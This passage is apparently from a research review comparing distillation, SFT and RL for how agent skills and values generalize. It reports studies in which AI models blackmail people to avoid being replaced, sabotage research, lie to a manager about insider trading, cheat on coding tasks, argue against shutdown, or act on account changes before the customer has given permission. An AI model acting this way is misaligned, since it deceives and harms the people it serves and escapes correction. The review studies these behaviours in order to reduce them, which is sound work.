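| OPD | 20.0 | 36.3 |
| Step-wise OPD with GRPO | 24.2 | 43.0 |

With the teacher scoring 61.6, the 1.7B student's distillation ratio rose from 43% with ordinary OPD to 58% with the full method. Some of this gain came from the added RL reward, since step-wise OPD without it scored 40.8, a ratio of 53%. The recovered share means little here because GRPO doesn't clearly beat SFT, and both left the smaller student below its starting score. During GRPO training, the small models eventually stopped using the tool over multiple steps, perhaps because they succeeded too rarely to learn from the reward.

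The 1.7B student scored only 31.9 when the teacher's signal was discarded entirely after the first faulty call, compared with 34.7 when every step had equal weight. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, text that follows a mistake is still worth training on, as long as the teacher's corrections are reliable. Zhong and colleagues included both SFT and RL baselines, but the problems came from subjects covered in training and the agent used the same Python tool throughout, so their study provides little evidence about unfamiliar environments.

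### A habit from household tasks that ruins customer service

Only the third study, *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests distilled agents in environments absent from their training. It trains copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with OPD on one kind of task and tests them on the others. ReAct is the common format in which an agent alternates between written reasoning and actions. The customer-service tasks come from τ²-bench, where an agent helps simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The agent must ask for missing information and get permission before changing an account. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

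| Trained on | Household (ALFWorld) | Customer service | Mathematics with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 41.5 | 16.7 |
| Mathematics with Python | 40.2 | 51.0 | 52.4 |
| Mathematics without tools | 21.4 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| Household | 85.5 | 6.6 | 38.3 |
| Customer service | 22.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 |

Training with Python transferred well to household and retail tasks. In household tasks, the student repeated the same action less often and kept searching longer. In retail tasks, it looked up the necessary account information more reliably before acting.

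The untrained student solved more of the same mathematics problems without the Python tool (42.4%) than with it. After training on household tasks or on mathematics without tools, the student tried to use Python on fewer than 15% of problems, down from 70.4%. Much of its apparent improvement in the last column probably came from using the tool less.

After household training, the student lost almost all of its ability to serve customers. In one transcript, it writes a request for the customer's user ID and, in the same turn, looks up "sara_doe_496", an example ID from the tool's documentation. The software hides any text that accompanies a tool call, so the customer never sees the request. After household training, 94.3% of the turns that contained such a request also contained a tool call, compared with 0.04% before. In 55.8% of conversations, the student made a call that depended on information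 or permission it had asked for but not yet received.

The teacher, a 30B model trained with RL on household tasks, solved 46.0% of the customer-service tasks and combined a request with a call in only 0.67% of such turns, so the student did not copy this habit from how its teacher dealt with customers. The teacher scored the student only on household tasks, where every new observation comes from an action and there is no customer to wait for. As with the unchanging rule in the card game, nothing in training distinguished "act now" from "act when you have what you need".

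This limits the earlier finding by Li, Kong and colleagues that students approach their teachers even in subjects they haven't trained on. Their clearest results came from teachers that shared the student's base model. The Python teacher did too, and its student transferred well, whereas the household teacher came from a larger base model. But the customer-service teacher also came from the larger model, and its student improved on the other tasks, so the difference in base model alone can't explain the damage.

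Kong and colleagues found a partial remedy that needs no customer-service data. For each token, they measured how much the teacher's RL training had changed its log-probability:

Δ = log π_after(yₜ | sₜ) − log π_before(yₜ | sₜ)

They then ignored the 5% of tokens with the lowest Δ, the ones RL had discouraged most. After 20 updates, the student solved 29.9% of customer-service tasks instead of 11.5%, which is about 61% of the way back to its original score. It still solved 76.6% of household tasks, though several less effective remedies left that score higher. Ignoring only the markers around tool calls did not help (4.9%). Training on both customer service and household tasks raised the customer-service score to 68.9%, but customer service was then no longer an unfamiliar environment.

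The striking contrast between the RL-trained teacher and its distilled student doesn't show that OPD generalizes worse than RL, because the teacher was much larger and the student's learning rate was ten times that of the teacher's RL training. The study also has no SFT baseline, and no 4B model trained with RL on household tasks for direct comparison.

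## Values and conduct in situations unlike the training examples

Kong and colleagues' customer-service tasks have a correct outcome, but there is no answer key for how an agent should respond when it learns that its operators plan to replace it. Developers instead write a description of the conduct they want, and another language model usually grades the responses.

One common test is the honeypot, a fictional scenario that tempts a model to misbehave. In a well-known example, an agent that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. The agent can threaten to reveal the affair or accept being wiped.

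### Good conduct with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this kind of misbehaviour in its Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged across three honeypots that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained the model on scenarios very similar to the test. They ran SFT on about 10,000 of the model's own responses, selected because the model had resisted the temptation, but the rate at which it gave in on the test only fell to 15%.

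They then had the model write new responses after adding instructions to its prompt, for instance to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The new responses reached the same decisions but were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, and SFT on them worked far better.

| SFT data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
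|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, responses with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last dataset is the least like the test. In its examples, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much freedom to give automated defences that can act faster than human staff but might cut off customers. Training on this dataset worked as well as training on 28 times as much honeypot data. It also produced the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, where the honeypot data brought little improvement.

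Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

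The quality of the advice strongly affected the results. As a last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Training on the responses without this rewriting gave a misbehaviour rate of 19%, almost as high as with no training.

### Why the model's own good responses taught so little

Claude wrote the responses in all these datasets, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from what the responses contained. This counts against the view that self-generated text is enough for behaviour to generalize.

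A rough calculation, which is not part of Kutasov and colleagues' work, suggests why the first dataset had so little effect. Suppose that the model also misbehaved in 22% of the training scenarios. Filtering removes those responses and leaves the other 78% just as the model would have written them. The distance between the filtered responses and the model's own distribution is then

KL(filtered responses ‖ model) = ln(1/0.78) ≈ 0.25 nats per response

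and the transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens. With no filtering at all, the average update would have been zero. The model was mostly practising what it already did. Responses written under extra instructions differ from its usual ones in many more places, so they give SFT more to teach.

One variant fits this explanation. The researchers trained the model to give good responses to prompts that told it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Such prompts initially make good behaviour less likely, and the researchers report that training on them lowered the misbehaviour rate further.

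However, Claude wrote these responses before training began, as in Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT runs, so the result doesn't show that RL on the same scenarios would do badly. Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same prompts in RL with similar effects, but they don't report a direct comparison.

It's also hard to tell whether the reasons themselves made the difference, since the better responses may have been better in other ways. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this with a much simpler behaviour in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it for things like gift advice. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its answers, the rate rose to 94.5%. A sentence saying only that the question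 came from a larger set also raised the rate, to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why. The stated reason clearly helped, but much of the effect did not depend on what the sentence said.

They also found that concern for animals and a tendency to argue against being shut down were both stronger after training on responses that gave the relevant values as reasons than after training on responses that made similar recommendations on practical grounds.

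The same study compared training text rewritten by GPT-4.1 with text rewritten by the student, Qwen3.5-4B. In both cases, GPT-4.1 wrote the original responses, and the rewrites were meant to bring out the reasons. The student learned both behaviours more strongly from GPT-4.1's rewrites, but it kept more of its score on graduate-level science questions when trained on its own. Training on text close to what the student would write apparently does less damage to its existing abilities but is also less effective at teaching new behaviour.

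Mixing in the model's own answers during training can avoid some of this trade-off. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on value-laden responses by Claude, together with Qwen's own answers to unrelated questions. This recovered most of the lost science score and kept misbehaviour in honeypots low. Using Claude's answers to those questions instead did not restore the score. Adding Qwen's own answers only after the value training restored it but weakened the new behaviour.

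### How much earlier documents change the result

Demonstrations are often consistent with more than one reason for the behaviour, and the reason a model has been given can change how it generalises from them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called midtraining, in which they trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on documents about the values the model should have. One copy's documents attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. Both copies then received identical SFT on the cheese preferences. The first copy went on to prefer more affordable options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

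In a more realistic experiment, the midtraining documents explained why an AI should accept its own replacement. Midtraining followed by SFT on simple conversations reduced misbehaviour in honeypots from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. SFT alone, on conversations that included step-by-step reasoning, reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively. For Qwen3-32B, the gap between the two methods closed when the researchers used much more SFT data.

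Kutasov and colleagues trained a Claude model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. They then ran RL on several versions of a smaller Claude model, and the benefits of the document training persisted.

OpenAI had less success in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). Its researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that make good choices and another on the same number about AIs that make bad ones. Both models, similar in size to o4-mini, then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The first model did better on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. On tests of agents, the two models and a third without midtraining had similar average scores, and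 on one chat test the model trained on bad examples came out ahead.

The later training may explain the conflict. Anthropic's RL stage rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. The documents also differed, and no experiment has separated the effects of these two differences. Anthropic's result therefore doesn't show that good values would survive RL that rewards something else. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that encourages cheating.

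### Rewarding good conduct with RL

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested RL as a way to teach values in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations about them in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. In one conversation, a user wants to update the software on hundreds of warehouse robots just to make their lights brighter before an important visit. A good response suggests a safer option or a small test that can be undone.

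These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard RL data. The baseline model had the same starting point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the standard data. On new conversations about the trained traits, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607. The table compares the researchers' models with the baseline on tests built independently of the training data.

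| Trait data and tests | Tests improved | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| All domains, all tests | 44 of 53 | +9.1 points |
| All domains, only tests based on real user data | 14 of 16 | +3.6 points |
| Health only, tests outside health | 17 of 19 | +11.3 points |

In the first row, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The last row is the strongest evidence of generalization. A model whose trait data was all about health became less likely to cheat on impossible coding tasks (its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400) and less deceptive in its reasoning. In the opposite experiment, a model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health tests.

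Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran a control that separates the effect of the reward from that of the data. It used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model trained with the trait rewards improved significantly on seven. Both models trained on their own responses, so this time the text was on-policy. This supports the conclusion from Anthropic's experiments more directly, because training a model on its own text improved its conduct only when the reward favoured good conduct.

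Part of the improvement came with more refusals. On the alignment tests, the refusal rate was 23.9% for the trait-trained model and 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. But refusals can't account for most of the gain, since the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions that neither model refused.

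The smaller gain on real user data is probably a better guide to ordinary use, although those tests also cover different behaviours. The error bars cover only the choice of test samples, so variation between training runs is another concern. The trait-trained model scored 7.1 points higher than the baseline on a software engineering test, which is surprising because conversations about values had replaced some of its standard training.

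The researchers also tried to push the models towards bad behaviour. On five health and mental health tests, a prompt telling the model to give poor medical guidance lowered the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model's average fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for careful guidance helped both models equally, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

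In a harsher test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. On three general alignment tests, the trait-trained model's scores fell by an average of 0.26 points less than a comparison model's. However, the comparison model had received no RL, so ordinary RL might have given the same protection. In their blog summary, the researchers call this evidence preliminary for the same reason.

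These experiments show that the right reward can improve conduct well beyond the training domains. None of them included an SFT model, so they don't show that RL does this better than SFT on good demonstrations.

### One constitution and several training methods

Baseten's *Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026) comes much closer to a direct comparison. The experiment was small, and Baseten has a commercial interest in model training because it sells infrastructure for AI models. Baseten trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 in several ways to follow a shortened version of Claude's constitution. It gave the constitution only to a teacher or a judge, not to the student model.

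The training prompts came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and concerned violence, privacy violations and help with crimes. The test used BullshitBench, a set of questions that sound plausible but make no sense, and a good response points this out. One question assumes that programmers will soon accept 100% of an AI's suggestions because the rate has been rising by 8 percentage points a quarter. Baseten used 50 of these questions, with a panel of three judges scoring the responses, and rewrote another 50 as sensible questions to check that the models didn't reject everything.

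| Method | Who wrote the text | Signal | Result on nonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative SFT, judged by Qwen | Qwen, before training | Next token | Same as base model |
| Off-policy self-distillation | The teacher | Score for each token | Same as base model |
| RL (GRPO) | The student | One reward per response | Same as base model |
| On-policy self-distillation | The student | Score for each token | Clearly better |

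In iterative SFT, a judge criticizes the model's response, the model revises it up to three times, and ordinary SFT follows. Another version, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, also failed to improve the model's handling of nonsense and was the only method that made the model less helpful on the sensible questions. The RL run also used Sonnet 4.6, and based 70% of the reward on correctness and 30% on tone. In self-distillation, the teacher had the constitution in its prompt.

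On-policy self-distillation raised the 4-billion-parameter model to about the level of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on this test, without making it refuse sensible questions. The recovered share is undefined because RL and the self-judged SFT both matched the base model.

Baseten concludes that the student has to write the training text and that the training signal has to cover every token. The experiment supports this only for the settings it used. The off-policy run trained on the teacher's text with a loss designed for the student's own text, and Piskorz and colleagues' results suggest that using forward KL instead might have removed the difference between the on-policy and off-policy runs.

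RL's failure is also hard to interpret. Its reward was based on only two scores from Sonnet per response, whereas the distillation teacher had the whole constitution in its context, so the training signals differed in content as well as density. Jagadeesh and colleagues got broad transfer from RL with grading criteria written for each conversation, though with a much larger training run. The test also had only 50 questions, so each one changes the result by 2 percentage points.

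### Honesty training tested on insider trading

On-policy distillation also improved honesty in a larger study with an SFT baseline. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained seven open models on general honesty examples and tested them in a simulated investment firm. An agent receives a secret tip about a merger and can illegally trade on it. It then reports to its manager, who asks directly whether it knew about the merger. The researchers tested single agents and teams of three, under pressures such as a threat to the firm's survival.

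The table shows the share of all runs in which the agent made the trade, hid the reason in its report and kept lying when questioned.

| | Before training | SFT | SFT, then OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Team of three | 62% | 30% | 15% |

None of the training data involved trading, so the insider-trading test is a real shift from the training examples. Much of SFT's benefit came from preventing insider trades rather than from making agents admit to them. In teams, SFT cut the share of runs with an insider trade from 68% to 37%. Among runs with an insider trade, the share that ended in sustained lying fell only from about 91% to 81%.

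The teacher in on-policy distillation was the smallest model in each family, which had first been trained for honesty. The students, some almost nine times as large, mostly kept their abilities, with a biggest drop of 3.19 points on three ordinary tests. A teacher can evidently improve the conduct of a more capable student.

It is less clear how much of the further improvement came from on-policy text. OPD was an extra stage with extra prompts, and the researchers didn't test additional SFT on those prompts instead. They also updated all of the teacher's weights but trained only small add-on matrices in the students, so the teacher may have learned honesty more thoroughly. The extra stage didn't help in every setting. When a team of Llama-3.1-8B agents faced a high risk of getting caught, sustained lying rose slightly, from 12% after SFT to 14% after OPD. There was no RL baseline, so the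 recovered share can't be computed.

### A bad teacher and harmless text

If a teacher can pass on honesty through unrelated prompts, a bad teacher may also pass on its faults this way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested this with three training methods in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned a model on bad medical or sports responses to make teachers, then trained fresh copies of the original model on harmless prompts. They removed harmful responses from the teachers' text before using it for SFT and off-policy distillation.

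In the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct experiments, the original model gave coherent but harmful or false responses 6.7% of the time, and the teachers did so 83.3% of the time.

| Method | Varied everyday prompts | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| OPD | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

With everyday prompts, the distillation ratio, where higher is worse in this case, was 66% for SFT, 79% for OPD and 85% for off-policy distillation. OPD did not protect the student, even though the student wrote its own training text. When the researchers filtered out the students' harmful responses during OPD, which removed 15% to 20% of the text, the students became just as misaligned. The teacher's scores on harmless text therefore shifted the students' behaviour more generally, beyond amplifying bad responses they already gave.

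Li, Jiang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation with reverse KL gave student models some temporary protection from an isolated error in the teacher. A broad disposition seems to pass from teacher to student more easily, perhaps because it slightly changes the probabilities of many ordinary tokens.

The data still affected how much misbehaviour the students learned. They picked up far less from mathematics prompts, even though there were about six times as many of them. But the teacher determined where the misbehaviour appeared. Students of a teacher trained to give bad medical tutoring did worst on medical advice and tutoring, even when a model with a different fault had written the training responses. A well-behaved teacher also brought misaligned students back close to normal with all three methods.

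### Misbehaviour that returns with a familiar prompt

Some models misbehave only when something in the prompt resembles their training. Earlier research found that models trained to write insecure computer code can begin to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that mixing good examples with the bad ones may only hide this problem, even though it appears to prevent it.

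In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned response when a user was bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 90% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful responses. The misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on standard questions but reached 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled code.

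The effect also appears after inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. The aim is to keep a model trained to give wrong answers from becoming dishonest in general. To test whether on-policy text helps, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under such an instruction, using wrong answers written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by Qwen3-32B. They then asked unrelated questions with the same instruction in the prompt. The model gave misaligned responses 11.6% of the time after training on its own text and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. When the instruction was instead to give right answers, the model trained on its own text showed no misalignment.

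DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own text, but Qwen3-32B did not. In a further experiment with these two models, the problem generally got worse as the training text became less probable for the model being trained. As in Anthropic's first honeypot experiment, the models wrote the text in advance and were then trained on it with SFT, so the training was only loosely "on-policy".

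Adding reasoning to the training responses also reduced the problem. With text from Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the responses included the reasoning behind the wrong answers. This resembles the benefit of explicit reasons in *Teaching Claude Why*, but the reasoning does not account for the whole drop. The rate fell to 6.3% even when the researchers generated the responses in the same way and then deleted the reasoning.

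Dubiński and colleagues did no RL, but they discuss an earlier Anthropic study of models that had learned to cheat during RL. Safety training on chat prompts removed the resulting misbehaviour from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agents. Inoculation prompting during RL reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. When Anthropic instead rewrote the prompts of existing responses and ran SFT on them, misalignment remained, especially in agents. This is some evidence for RL, but Anthropic tested the RL models without the inoculation instruction in the prompt. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, putting that instruction back brought out the misbehaviour.
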